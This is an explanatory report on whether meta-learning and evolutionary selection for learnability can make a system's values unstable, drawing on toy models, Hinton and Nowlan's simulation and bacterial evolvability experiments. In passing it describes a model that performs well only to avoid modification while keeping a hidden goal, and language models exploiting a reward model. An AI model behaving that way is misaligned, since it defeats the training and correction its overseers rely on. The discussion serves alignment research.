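# Can optimizing for learnability cause drift in what a system values?

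## What the question asks

Value drift is a change over time in what a system pursues, not in what it believes or can do. Learnability is how quickly and how well a system improves when it meets a new task. Natural selection has favoured learnability in many animals, and machine-learning researchers select for it deliberately in meta-learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. It is an open question whether this selection also makes a system's values unstable or leaves them unconstrained. No established field studies the question under one name. Evolutionary biology, meta-learning research and AI alignment theory contain parts of an answer, but the argument that joins them is mostly inference.

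### Two loops

In both cases, a slow outer loop selects among learners by how well they do. Within it, each learner does its own learning in a fast inner loop.

In animals, the outer loop is evolution and the inner loop is learning within a lifetime. Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, splits the inner loop in two, separating the learning of general structure over a lifetime from quick adaptation within one task, such as finding a restaurant in a new city. Each slower level gives the next faster one useful starting assumptions. For example, animals inherit a tendency to form place cells, which are neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular place, but they have to learn which cell goes with which place.

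For artificial agents, the outer loop is meta-training. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a robot chef that must work in kitchens it has never seen. Meta-training runs the robot through a range of kitchens and adjusts it so that it gets good at each one quickly. The alternative is to train it in a single kitchen and adjust it when it arrives in a new one. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) matches the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to individual learning.

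The meta-learning objective can be written as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, J_T\!\left(U_T^{k}(\theta)\right)\right]$$

Here θ is the learner's starting parameters, such as the initial weights of a neural network or, loosely, an animal's genome. T is a task drawn from a distribution 𝒟. U is one step of learning on that task, and the superscript k is the number of steps. J measures performance on T, and 𝔼 averages over tasks. The outer loop searches for the θ that maximizes this average. When k is above zero, J measures performance only after learning has changed the starting parameters. With k = 0 there is no such learning, so the formula describes ordinary training on many tasks.

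The best-known version comes from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017). Its learning step is ordinary gradient descent, θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where L is the error on the task and α is the step size. The algorithm draws a batch of tasks, computes a separate θ′ for each, and measures the error of each θ′ on fresh data from its task. The outer loop then adjusts θ to reduce the total of these errors, not the error of θ itself.

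Some meta-trained agents keep their weights fixed during a task and do their inner-loop learning through a running memory of their actions and the rewards that followed. Wang notes that, given enough training, the activity of such a network comes close to ideal Bayesian updating about which task it is in. This will matter for telling new values from new beliefs.

### Three things called learnability

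Learnability in the default sense above is a property of a system, but researchers also use the word for a property of a task. *No Regrets* (2024) defines the learnability of a task as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of attempts on which the agent currently succeeds. The factor p reflects how often the agent gets a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. The product peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, falls to 0.09 at a 90% success rate, and is zero for tasks that the agent always or never solves. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) applies the same measure to questions for language models. Under many training algorithms, a question with zero learnability contributes nothing to the update because every attempt earns the same reward. The measure, still used in work such as *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026),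 helps researchers decide what an agent should practise next but doesn't describe what the agent wants.

Strategy learnability is more closely related to values. The term comes from *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a toy model of reinforcement learning, in which training makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned reward. The model sorts each attempt at a task by whether the system reasoned about how to get reward or simply did the task. The system's skill at each of these two habits grows with use, at a rate the post calls the habit's learnability. A habit can become dominant because it earns more reward from the start, or because it starts level with the other and improves faster. *Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that skill gained through one habit never helps the other, and calls for experiments before anyone relies on the details.

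A developer who "optimizes for learnability" could be shaping a system to adapt quickly, choosing tasks of moderate difficulty, or unintentionally favouring whichever motive improves fastest. The main argument for drift concerns the first of these.

### Objectives outside and inside

The outer objective is the quantity that the outer loop selects for, such as genetic fitness or average reward. The internal objective is what the selected system pursues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the standard source for this distinction, and calls the two the base objective and the mesa-objective. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because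 it doesn't search. When training produces a model that is an optimizer, the paper calls that model a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being Greek for below, as "meta" is for above).

Their example from nature is the human brain. They offer it as an "evocative analogy" and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, but people mostly care about food, company and sex, and sometimes decide against having children.

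Two objectives can come apart because the outer loop never inspects the inner one. In the notation of Hubinger and colleagues,

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta})\right], \qquad \pi_{\theta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

The system picks the behaviour that best serves its internal objective, and training picks the system whose behaviour best serves the base objective. Any internal objective that produces the right behaviour during training therefore satisfies the base objective equally well.

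The same paper has an argument for why training on varied tasks might produce mesa-optimizers. Suppose an environment comes in N kinds, each needing its own policy, and the outer loop can apply P bits of optimization in total. It uses f(x) of them to build a learner that does x bits of search itself, and the rest to tune behaviour directly. The tuning is divided among all N kinds, while the search helps in every one, so each kind receives (P − f(x))/N + x bits. Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N, which means it is worth building in more search until one more bit of it requires N bits from the outer loop. A larger N therefore favours more search. The paper describes this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. The argument concerns whether a system has an internal objective, not whether that objective changes.

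Inner-loop learning and mesa-optimization are separate properties. A network could adapt to a new maze through habits without representing any goal, and a chess program can search for a win without learning anything between games. This report uses "internal objective" loosely enough to include systems that pursue things without explicit search, though the looser the definition, the harder it is to say that the objective has changed. The outer and internal objectives can also differ without a mesa-optimizer. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that errors of approximation, estimation and optimization guarantee some systematic deviation from the specified objective, however well the developer specified it.

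### Four outcomes that people call drift

Suppose a developer trains an agent to fetch objects in mazes. Each trial takes place in a new maze with several objects, one of which gives a reward when the agent carries it to the exit. Nobody tells the agent which one. It gets two practice episodes and then five that count. The outer objective is the number of rewarded objects it delivers in those five episodes, averaged over mazes.

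An agent can have a wrong but stable goal. Suppose that, through an oversight, the rewarded object is red in every training maze, and the agent comes to pursue red things. In a maze where the reward is for reaching a blue key, it skilfully walks past the key and collects a red mug. This adapts an example from Hubinger and colleagues, in which an agent is rewarded for reaching doors that all happen to be red. The failure is usually called goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. It is not drift, because the agent's goal has stayed the same since training ended.

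Training can leave a system's goal undetermined. In those mazes, "fetch red things" and "fetch whatever is rewarded" earn the same reward. If the developer trains twenty copies from different random starts, perhaps twelve will chase red and eight will chase reward. Each copy's goal may be steady, but its objective is unanchored because nothing in the selection process settled which goal it would have. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* makes a related point about reinforcement learning, that the solution a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to try early on. If all twenty copies chased red, that would point to a bias towards colour in the learner, and the goal would be wrong but not arbitrary.

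In the strict sense, value drift means that a system's goal changes with further learning. Suppose an agent trained in mazes goes to work in a warehouse, where it earns reward for moving heavy boxes and keeps learning. A month later, the developer returns it to the mazes. Practice episodes make it clear that taking a light key earns reward, but the agent carries off the heaviest object it can find.

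An agent's behavior can change because its beliefs change, even if its goal stays the same. An agent that wants whatever brings a reward will fetch the key in one maze, after discovering that the key is rewarded there, and the cup in the next. To an observer, its target keeps changing. Monkeys in an early experiment that Wang describes behaved like this. Every six trials they met two new objects, only one of which brought a reward, and after long training they learned to guess once and then go by the result. Their choices changed with every new pair, but there is no reason to think that what they wanted changed too.

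Under the formal account of meta-reinforcement learning, the natural first explanation for a meta-trained agent changing its target is that its beliefs have changed. Beck and colleagues treat the reward function of the current task as a hidden fact about the world. An agent can act optimally by tracking how probable each task is, given what it has seen, and acting on those probabilities, so its overall aim never has to change. The practical test is to reverse the evidence. An agent with new beliefs should switch back as soon as it sees that its old target is rewarded again, while an agent with new values should keep its new target unless further training changes it.

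An agent's values are harder to separate from its skills and beliefs when the inner loop updates its weights. After one gradient step on a maze where keys earn reward, the same changed weights carry the agent's skills, its beliefs and any aims it has. We can't tell from the score whether those weights now encode a belief that keys earn reward in this maze or an aim to get keys.

### The argument for drift

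The case that selection for learnability causes drift needs four premises.

1. The outer loop scores performance after learning.
2. Scoring after learning weakens selection on the objective a system starts with, or favours objectives that change easily.
3. The effect reaches values and not only skills.
4. Nothing else holds the values in place.

The premise that scoring comes after learning is the easiest to check, because it can often be read off the training setup. It holds by construction for the algorithm of Finn and colleagues. The general objective in Beck and colleagues leaves the first K episodes out of the score, so mistakes in the first episode lower the score only if K = 0. Evolution is an intermediate case, since a young animal gets time to learn but can die of a bad preference before it does. When a developer's training run scores a language model's answers without training the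 model further first, the premise fails for changes to the weights and holds at most for learning within a single conversation or task.

The claim about weakened selection covers two mechanisms that would have different effects. If learning can repair almost any starting objective within k steps, then starting objectives barely affect the score and selection has little effect on them, which biologists call masking. Starting objectives should then vary widely across separate lineages or training runs, and vary more as k grows. If selection instead favors ease of change, starting objectives should become easier to change over time, much as a lineage can gain evolvability, the capacity to produce heritable variation that helps it adapt. Finn and colleagues look for parameters "sensitive to changes in the task", so that a small update brings a large improvement. This supports the ease-of-change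 version, though they measure error on a task rather than anything like a goal.

The well-known Baldwin effect works in the other direction. Selection favours individuals born closer to the trait they would otherwise have to learn, so the trait gradually becomes innate. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) says this makes learning faster and more reliable but also more constrained and less flexible. An inherited preference that became more fixed over the generations in this way would count against the premise. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how long learning takes and how much it burdens the learner.

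Whether selection for learnable skills also makes values easier to change depends a good deal on what varies between tasks. Finn and colleagues allow a new task to bring either a new goal or a familiar goal in a new setting. If reaching the exit is rewarded in every maze, selection should favor a fixed desire for the exit and leave only route-finding flexible. Even if the rewarded object varies, a fixed desire for whatever is rewarded works as well as a desire that changes with the task. Hubinger and colleagues add that selection may build in specific desires because they spare the learner some reasoning. A child who avoids pain by instinct doesn't have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. This works only while the link between the desire and the outer objective stays fairly steady.

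Evidence for this premise would be an agent that keeps its maze skills, changes its target, and holds on to the new target when the evidence turns against it, while an agent that switches back at once would count against it. The toy model in *Physics of RL* does let speed of learning act on motives directly, but there one motive takes over and stays, so values change during training without lasting instability. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) may help with measurement, as it introduces a formal framework for working out which training pressures make a given trait more common.

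The premise that nothing else holds values in place is the hardest to establish. Weak selection doesn't change values by itself, so drift also needs a source of change. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a system that performs well only to avoid modification while it keeps some other goal. That goal hardly affects the system's output, so training hardly acts on it, and they expect it to be "effectively locked in" apart from random drift and any penalty on complexity. Whether an unselected goal drifts or stays fixed therefore depends on how much noise reaches it. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal are more worried. In their view, random drift can itself select for misalignment, and training can apply only finite selection pressure. Their example is language models that, after too much training on a fixed reward model, learn to exploit it with high-scoring words like "wedding".

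A direct test would continue training a system on tasks where its values don't affect its score, and measure those values along the way. If the values drifted, that would support the premise for that system. If they stayed the same, or returned after a disturbance, something other than the score would be keeping them in place. Explanations to be tested next would include penalties on complexity, a developer's later corrections, and the system's own efforts to keep its goals.

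## How scoring after learning can leave starting values unselected

If two animals inherit different tastes but both learn within a week to eat the same food, natural selection acts only weakly on the inherited difference. This effect is called masking. A model with a single inherited number shows how strong masking can be and what restores selection.

### A toy model of masking

Each task has a target a, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The learner starts every task at a position θ, which the outer loop chooses, and its loss is (θ − a)². It takes one step of gradient descent at rate α, and only then does the outer loop score it:

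$$\theta' = \theta - 2\alpha(\theta - a), \qquad \theta' - a = (1-2\alpha)(\theta - a)$$

The step multiplies the distance to the target by 1 − 2α, whichever target it is. Squaring that distance and averaging over the two targets gives the average loss after learning:

$$\bar{L}(\theta) = (1-2\alpha)^2\,(\theta^2 + 1)$$

The best starting value is θ = 0, the midpoint, which favors neither half of the tasks. A learner that starts at +1 is exactly right on half of its tasks, but it is so far off on the other half that its average loss is twice that of a learner that starts at 0.

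The factor (1 − 2α)² measures how steeply the score worsens as the start moves away from the middle. It is 1 with no learning, 0.64 at α = 0.1 and 0.04 at α = 0.4. At α = 0.5 it is zero, because one step reaches the target from any start. Every θ then scores the same, so the outer loop doesn't select among them. Many small steps can shrink the factor as much as one large step. After k steps it is (1 − 2α) to the power 2k, so ten steps at α = 0.1 reduce it to about 0.01.

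Pressure returns if learning costs something. Suppose the learner pays c(θ′ − θ)², a charge that grows with how far it has to move. The average loss becomes

$$\left[(1-2\alpha)^2 + 4c\alpha^2\right](\theta^2+1)$$

With a penalty on the distance moved during learning, the pressure at α = 0.5 is c instead of zero. Animals use time and energy to learn, and they make mistakes early on. The algorithm of Finn and colleagues doesn't penalize the distance moved, but a meta-training objective that counts reward from the first episode does penalize a slow start.

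The size of the effect also depends on how the outer loop turns scores into survival. With learning at α = 0.4, as without learning, a learner that starts at +1 has twice the loss of one that starts at zero, so an outer loop that ranked learners on perfectly measured scores would select the same learners either way. But learning shrinks the gap between the two losses from 1 to 0.04, so noise can hide it much more easily.

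Something similar happens in real networks. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) evolved neural networks to balance a pole on a moving platform. They let each network learn for 100 episodes, scored it, and bred the next generation from the pre-learning weights of the best scorers. After 2,000 generations, the networks kept the pole up for an average of 5.3 time steps before any learning, compared with 6.9 for untrained networks and the maximum of 1,000 for networks from an ordinary genetic algorithm, which scores networks without letting them learn first. On a second task, matching items to their attributes, 4,000 generations of the same procedure cut the training a network needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148, even though its error before learning stayed flat or rose.

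So selection did not act on how well the networks performed at birth, but it shaped their starting weights. The pole-balancing network also chose the same direction, left or right, as fully trained networks more often than expected by chance. Selection can still act on a starting value that looks useless, as it does in the toy model on θ = 0, which is wrong for every task.

### What weak selection does over time

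How far a weakly selected starting value wanders depends on what disturbs it, such as mutation. A simple way to model the balance between selection and such disturbances is

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-s)\,\theta_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here s is the share of the distance from the middle that selection removes in each generation, and ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over many generations, separate lineages settle into a spread around zero with standard deviation

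$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{2s - s^2}}$$

At s = 0.1 the spread is about 0.23, so lineages stay close to the middle. At s = 0.001 it is about 2.2, which puts a typical lineage beyond either target. That wider spread takes time to build up. After 100 generations it is about 0.95, only slightly less than the 1.0 that noise would produce without selection.

Masking lowers s. If s is proportional to the pressure in the toy model, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.4 divides s by 16. A lineage with s = 0.1 at the lower rate would have s = 0.00625 at the higher one, and the spread would grow from 0.23 to about 0.90. Little of this variation appears in the scores as long as every learner takes its learning step, but it would appear if learning were cut short.

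All of this assumes that the noise stays the same size as selection weakens. That is reasonable for mutation, but often wrong for meta-training by gradient descent, where part of the noise comes from the random choice of tasks. Suppose the outer loop draws one task at a time and takes a gradient step on the loss after learning. The update works out as

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-s)\,\theta_t + s\,a_t$$

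where a is the target of the task it drew. The noise now has standard deviation s, so masking shrinks the noise along with the pull. The long-run spread is the square root of s/(2 − s). At s = 0.1 that is again 0.23, but at s = 0.001 it is about 0.02, a hundredth of the figure for mutation.

In that case, a masked starting value would stay near its random initialization and would need about 700 updates to move halfway to the middle. Copies with different initializations would hold different values for a long time. In the previous section's terms, those values are unanchored but do not drift. Noise from other sources, such as updates for unrelated tasks that share the same weights, could still move them. I therefore expect masking to cause drift more readily in evolving populations than in gradient-trained networks, though this is an inference from a very simple model.

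### The persistent question marks

Masking appeared almost by accident in the best-known simulation of learning inside evolution, Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each simulated organism had 20 genes, one for each possible connection in a small neural network. A gene could take three forms, or alleles: one made the connection, one left it out, and one, written "?", installed a switch for learning to set. Only one of the roughly one million possible arrangements of connections improved fitness. An organism learned by guessing settings for its switches at random and stopped if it hit the right arrangement.

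Harvey (1993) re-ran the model in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks* and listed its parameters. The population has 1,000 members, each allowed up to 1,000 guesses. At the start, half of all alleles are learnable, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong. Fitness ranges from 1 for an organism that never succeeds to 20 for one that needs no guesses.

Evolution without learning never solved the problem. With learning, wrong alleles soon disappeared and right ones spread, but the learnable ones declined slowly and many seemed likely to remain. Hinton and Nowlan noted that there was "very little selective pressure" to specify the last few connections genetically, because organisms could nearly always set them correctly in a few guesses. Harvey's fitness values show how weak this pressure was. The last column of the table below is calculated from these values, and every organism in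 the table has right alleles wherever it doesn't have learnable ones.

| Learnable alleles | Expected fitness | Gain from replacing one with the right allele |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.009 | 0.9% |
| 15 | 1.287 | 22% |
| 12 | 3.140 | 58% |
| 10 | 7.868 | 48% |
| 8 | 15.233 | 15% |
| 4 | 19.696 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 19.962 | 0.2% |

Selection is weak at both ends of the table. An organism that has to guess all 20 switch settings will almost certainly fail, and so will a relative with slightly fewer to guess. An organism with only one switch left to set succeeds in a guess or two, so starting with that switch already set correctly would gain it almost nothing.

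Harvey tried to explain why the learnable alleles, the question marks, lasted. Around generations 5 to 15 the first successful organism appears, with nearly 20 times the fitness of the others. Within about ten more generations, half or more of the gene pool typically descends from it, and any learnable alleles it happened to carry spread too, which geneticists call hitch-hiking. The population is then nearly uniform in fitness, and genetic drift takes over, meaning that the number of copies of each allele passed on fluctuates randomly until every organism has the same allele at a given position. In 20 runs of 500 generations, the final share of learnable alleles ranged from 6% to 20%, and in all but one run the whole population had become stuck with a learnable allele in at least one position. Harvey could not explain why Hinton and Nowlan's graph suggests a higher share, about 45%.

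The paper's numbers imply that hitch-hiking is an essential part of the explanation, although Harvey presents the explanation as drift. Drift should overpower selection when 2sN is well below 1, where N is the population size and s is the right allele's relative advantage. For an organism with one learnable allele left, 2sN is 3.8, and with four left it is about 15, so the right allele should usually have won. It lost in some positions because the first winner's descendants had almost eliminated it before drift began.

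In the simulation, learnable alleles survived because learning could set them correctly, while wrong alleles disappeared early because guessing couldn't repair them. If the same holds for values, masking protects only starting values that learning reliably corrects, and selection still acts on preferences the learner can't unlearn.

### When learning strengthens selection

Hinton and Nowlan built their model to demonstrate the Baldwin effect, by which learned traits become innate. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a commentary on their paper, explains that learning gives value to a partial set of the required genes, which would otherwise be useless. Organisms with part of the answer can learn the rest, so they leave more offspring. What they learn doesn't pass into their genes, but recombination of those genes produces offspring with less to learn. The replacement of a learned trait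 by an inherited one is called genetic assimilation, a term from the biologist Conrad Waddington.

The toy model also shows assimilation if the target stops varying. With a = +1 in every task, the average loss after learning is (1 − 2α)²(θ − 1)², and the best starting value is θ = +1. A penalty on learning then keeps pulling θ towards +1 even when learning is perfect. With two equally common targets, the same penalty pulled θ towards 0. If the target is +1 in 90% of tasks, the best starting value is 0.8. The penalty therefore favours a strong inherited disposition in a stable world and a weak one in a variable world, and it counteracts random drift in both.

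Learning speeds up selection when it raises the ratio of the fitter genotype's fitness to its competitor's, and slows selection when it lowers that ratio. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, an organism with ten right alleles and ten undecided is nearly as fit as one with eleven right and nine undecided if the undecided connections get a single random setting for life, because both nearly always fail. With a thousand guesses each, the second organism is 48% fitter. Near the solution, learning shrinks the advantage. An organism with every connection right is about 20 times as fit as one with a single connection fixed wrong, but only 0.2% fitter than one that can learn that connection.

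This would explain why an intermediate amount of learning can be best for evolution. In simulations, Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, found that networks evolved slowly with no learning or too much, and fastest in between. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, make a similar point about assimilation, which is that there is little pressure to encode a trait genetically if it is too easy to learn. Biologists have tested a related trade-off in flies that can inherit a preference or learn it.

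Learning doesn't always help. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, evolved populations of 60 agents in three small abstract worlds, each with 16 states and four actions. Learning reliably improved performance in only one world, where the agents' innate behaviour also improved over the generations, as Baldwin would have predicted. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found something closer to masking, because learning kept poorly adapted agents alive in a setting where evolution alone led to extinction.

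### Agents that inherit an evaluation

In Hinton and Nowlan's model, the experimenters decided when an organism had learned successfully. In a 1991 simulation that Mitchell and Forrest describe, David Ackley and Michael Littman instead gave each agent its own inherited evaluation. This design separates what an agent does from what it is trying to achieve, and Batali and Grundy later based their learning agents on it. Ackley and Littman's agents lived on a grid with food, predators and hiding places. Each agent inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network rated the agent's current situation, and its weights never changed during the agent's life. The action network chose where to move, and its weights changed through learning so that the agent became more likely to repeat moves that raised the evaluation. Agents with enough energy reproduced, and there was no separate fitness score.

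Ackley and Littman compared how long populations lasted before extinction. Those with both evolution and learning lasted longest, those with learning alone lasted nearly as long, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner. They also looked at how much the genes related to approaching food varied across the population. In early generations, the evaluation genes, which made being near food feel good, were fairly constant, while the genes for the initial action weights varied. Later in the run the pattern reversed, as the action genes became more constant and the evaluation genes more variable.

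They interpreted this as a version of the Baldwin effect. At first, agents had to learn to approach food, and they could learn this only if they rated food highly, so selection preserved the high rating. Once agents inherited the habit of approaching food, the rating mattered less and the genes for it were freer to vary. Hinton and Nowlan had anticipated something like this in a footnote. They wrote that learning needs an ability to recognize success, so some traits that are now innate may once have been behavioural goals of an organism's ancestors.

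This is the closest any of these simulations comes to a starting value no longer being selected for, but Ackley and Littman measured variation between agents, which is only indirect evidence about selection. Harvey's runs show that genes can become uniform through hitch-hiking and drift without being useful. A stronger test would compare the evaluation genes with genes that have no effect on behaviour. Mitchell and Forrest add that nobody had fully analysed the effect or determined its strength.

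*Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) supports part of the original result. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo point out that Ackley and Littman gave few of their settings and no statistical tests. They rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent, stopping each trial at 2,000 time steps. Populations of neural-network agents with both evolution and learning survived for 1,075 steps on average, those with learning alone for 1,015, and those with evolution alone for 837, slightly worse than agents that moved at random. This order matches the original, but their statistics cover survival, not the reversal in the genes.

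### What would make a disposition a value

In the toy model, θ is only a starting disposition. It determines what the learner does before it gets any feedback, but it doesn't affect what counts as success. A learner that starts at +0.8 has no preference for being near +1. When the task's target is −1, it moves towards −1 as readily as any other learner, and at α = 0.5 its original leaning is gone after one step. To count as a value, θ would have to guide the learning, or at least survive it and keep influencing choices in new situations.

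Adding a second inherited number makes the difference visible. Let v be the position that the learner itself evaluates as best, and let learning move it towards v instead of towards the true target:

$$\theta' = (1-2\alpha)\,\theta + 2\alpha v$$

Suppose the true target a is the same in every task. If the evaluation v is correct, an error in the starting disposition θ adds (1 − 2α)²(θ − a)² to the loss after learning. If θ is correct, an error in v adds 4α²(v − a)². The coefficients measure the selection pressure on each. At α = 0.1, they are 0.64 for θ and 0.04 for v. At α = 0.4, these values are reversed, and at α = 0.5, the loss depends only on v, so there is no selection pressure on θ.

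In this version, learning hides errors in the agent's initial behaviour from selection and exposes errors in what it learns to seek. That matches the early phase of Ackley and Littman's runs, when the evaluation genes were the ones that stayed constant. The later phase would follow if inherited habits came to replace learning, which here means a fall in α. Batali and Grundy argue for a similar conclusion. An animal can learn from its actions only if something evaluates their results. If the animal learned that evaluation too, it would need another evaluation to learn it by, so at least one has to be innate. They expect strong selection for the accuracy of the innate evaluation, because an animal that favours harmful actions will learn to perform them.

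Griffioen and colleagues show how easily learning can override a disposition that the evaluation leaves out. Their agents decided for themselves when to mate, and learning could change how inclined they were to do it. When the reward for learning depended only on energy, the agents lost interest in mating. A specific reward for mating, which the paper compares to pleasure, removed the problem. (Rewards that an outer loop selects because they teach well raise further questions, which belong to a later section.)

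The source of the feedback matters to the argument about value drift. An animal has no direct measure of its fitness and has to rely on its inherited evaluation, because, as *Learning and evolution* observes, its senses indicate only very indirectly how well it is doing. In the algorithm of Finn and colleagues, by contrast, the developer's loss function directs every inner step. If a starting network leans towards the wrong goal, the same step that improves its skills may also correct the leaning, and selection on the leaning would then be weak. Masking of values, as opposed to habits, is therefore more plausible in systems that learn from external feedback. A developer could test this by meta-training several groups of agents, each with a different number of inner steps, and measuring which goals the agents pursue before any learning. If learning masks values, those starting goals should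 differ more between separately trained agents as the number of steps grows.

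## How natural selection shapes the capacity to evolve

Masking would let inherited values vary because selection barely acts on them. Selection can also favour evolvability, a lineage's capacity to change in useful ways. If that made an animal's internal objective easier to change, its descendants would be more likely to pursue different things. Each animal could still keep the same objective all its life, since evolvability concerns differences between parents and offspring.

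### Variety and adaptation

Biologists do not agree on a definition of evolvability. Palmer and Feldman (2012), in *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability*, compare several, which differ over whether the variation has to be useful and over whether evolvability belongs to an organism, a genotype or a whole population. Most measures capture either variety or adaptation. A diversity measure counts how many different phenotypes, meaning bodies or behaviours, appear among a genotype's mutated offspring. An adaptation measure records how fit the descendants are k generations after the environment changes:

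$$A_k(g)=\mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[F_T\big(\text{descendants of } g \text{ after } k \text{ generations}\big)\right]$$

Here g is the starting genotype, T is a new environment and F is average fitness in it. The formula has the same form as the meta-learning objective, with k generations of mutation and selection in place of k steps of learning. *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective* (Frans and Witkowski, 2021) draws this parallel and proposes evolving populations as a way to do meta-learning with less compute.

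A lineage can tolerate more genetic diversity without evolving new traits faster. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave *E. coli* bacteria either one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein, then selected for a change of colour. Bacteria with two copies accumulated more mutations and tolerated more genetic diversity, but they did not consistently evolve the new colour faster, and one of the copies often stopped working.

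The diversity measure tracks value drift more directly, because an offspring with a new objective has changed whether or not the change helps it. But selection acts on how well descendants do, so it should increase variety only where variety helps them.

### How selection can favour a benefit to descendants

A gene that raises the mutation rate does nothing useful for its carrier, and many of the mutations it causes are harmful. In organisms that reproduce asexually, it can still spread by hitch-hiking, because it stays in the same genome as any beneficial mutation it causes. Richard Lenski's long-term experiment has followed 12 populations of *E. coli* through more than 60,000 generations in an unchanging laboratory environment. According to *Idiosyncratic Purifying Selection on Metabolic Enzymes in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, several of these populations evolved higher mutation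 rates through defects in DNA repair, and they tend to adapt faster than the rest.

Whether a high mutation rate lasts depends on how often the environment changes. Palmer and Feldman simulated organisms with two genes. One gene had two forms, each raising fitness by 10% in a different one of two environments. The other gene set the rate at which the first mutated, from once in 100 copies to once in 100 million. Every organism started with the wrong form for its environment. When the environment stayed constant and the population was very large, the lineage with the highest mutation rate was the most common after 100 generations because it acquired the right form soonest. By generation 1,000, a lineage with a tenth of that rate had overtaken it, since fewer of its members mutated back to the wrong form. Lineages with lower and lower rates then took the lead in turn.

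When the environment switched at random, every T generations on average, the winning mutation rate was about 1/T. A short calculation shows why. Let μ be the mutation rate and s the advantage of the right form. Just before a switch, roughly a fraction μ/s of the lineage carries the form that will do better afterwards. Those organisms then multiply for T generations, losing a fraction μ of their offspring to mutation each time. The lineage's growth between switches is therefore roughly proportional to

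$$\frac{\mu}{s}\,(1+s)^{T}\,e^{-\mu T}$$

The logarithm of this depends on μ only through ln μ − μT, which is largest at μ = 1/T. With T = 1,000, a lineage that mutates at the best rate outgrows one with a tenth of that rate by a factor of about 4 per switch, and one with ten times that rate by a factor of about 800. So in this model, too much mutability is far worse for a lineage than too little. The calculation assumes a large population and enough time between switches for the better form to take over.

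If this rule held for each trait separately, traits that need to change often would mutate often, and traits that work the same way in every environment would rarely mutate. But a defect in DNA repair raises the mutation rate throughout the genome, including in genes that would be better unchanged.

### A switch that evolved in bacteria

Selection can also act on whole lineages, when those that fail to adapt die out and others replace them. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) imposed this kind of selection on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. One type of the bacterium makes cellulose and forms a mat at the surface of the liquid it lives in. Mutants that make no cellulose can colonise the mat and use up the oxygen, which favours mat-formers again.

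The researchers started each tube from a single type and gave it six days (for mat-formers) or three days (for non-mat-formers) to produce mutants of the other type. If mutants appeared, one colony of them founded the next tube, so the lineage had to switch type again in every tube. If none appeared, the lineage counted as extinct, and the researchers replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage. The experiment ran for three years with four groups of eight lineages.

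One group died out at the 48th switch. In two others, a lineage with a broken DNA-repair gene took over, and mutation rates across the genome rose 300-fold and 350-fold. The last group kept its normal genome-wide mutation rate and completed 80 switches. Its lineages came to rely on a single regulatory gene, which they mostly turned off and on by gaining or losing copies of a seven-letter DNA sequence. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so one extra copy shifts how the rest of the gene is read, and losing the copy restores it. Cells often add or drop a copy of a repeated sequence when they replicate DNA, especially when there are many repeats. With six copies, the gene mutated this way about 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor. Where lineages used the repeat, extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per switch.

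In the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), Rainey describes the result as evolution gaining what appears to be foresight, though no step required any. Mutations repeatedly weakened the regulatory gene, and others compensated by increasing its transcription, the copying of DNA into RNA. Each of these mutations spread because it put the cell in the state it needed at the time. But transcription also makes mutations more likely, and it had risen to 30 times its original level by the time the repeat became established.

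Barnett and colleagues then made the task harder by cutting the population 30-fold and allowing only 24 hours per switch. They started 32 lineages, each with one extra copy of the sequence. Every lineage that made its first switch by losing that copy died out at the next switch. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had up to 16.

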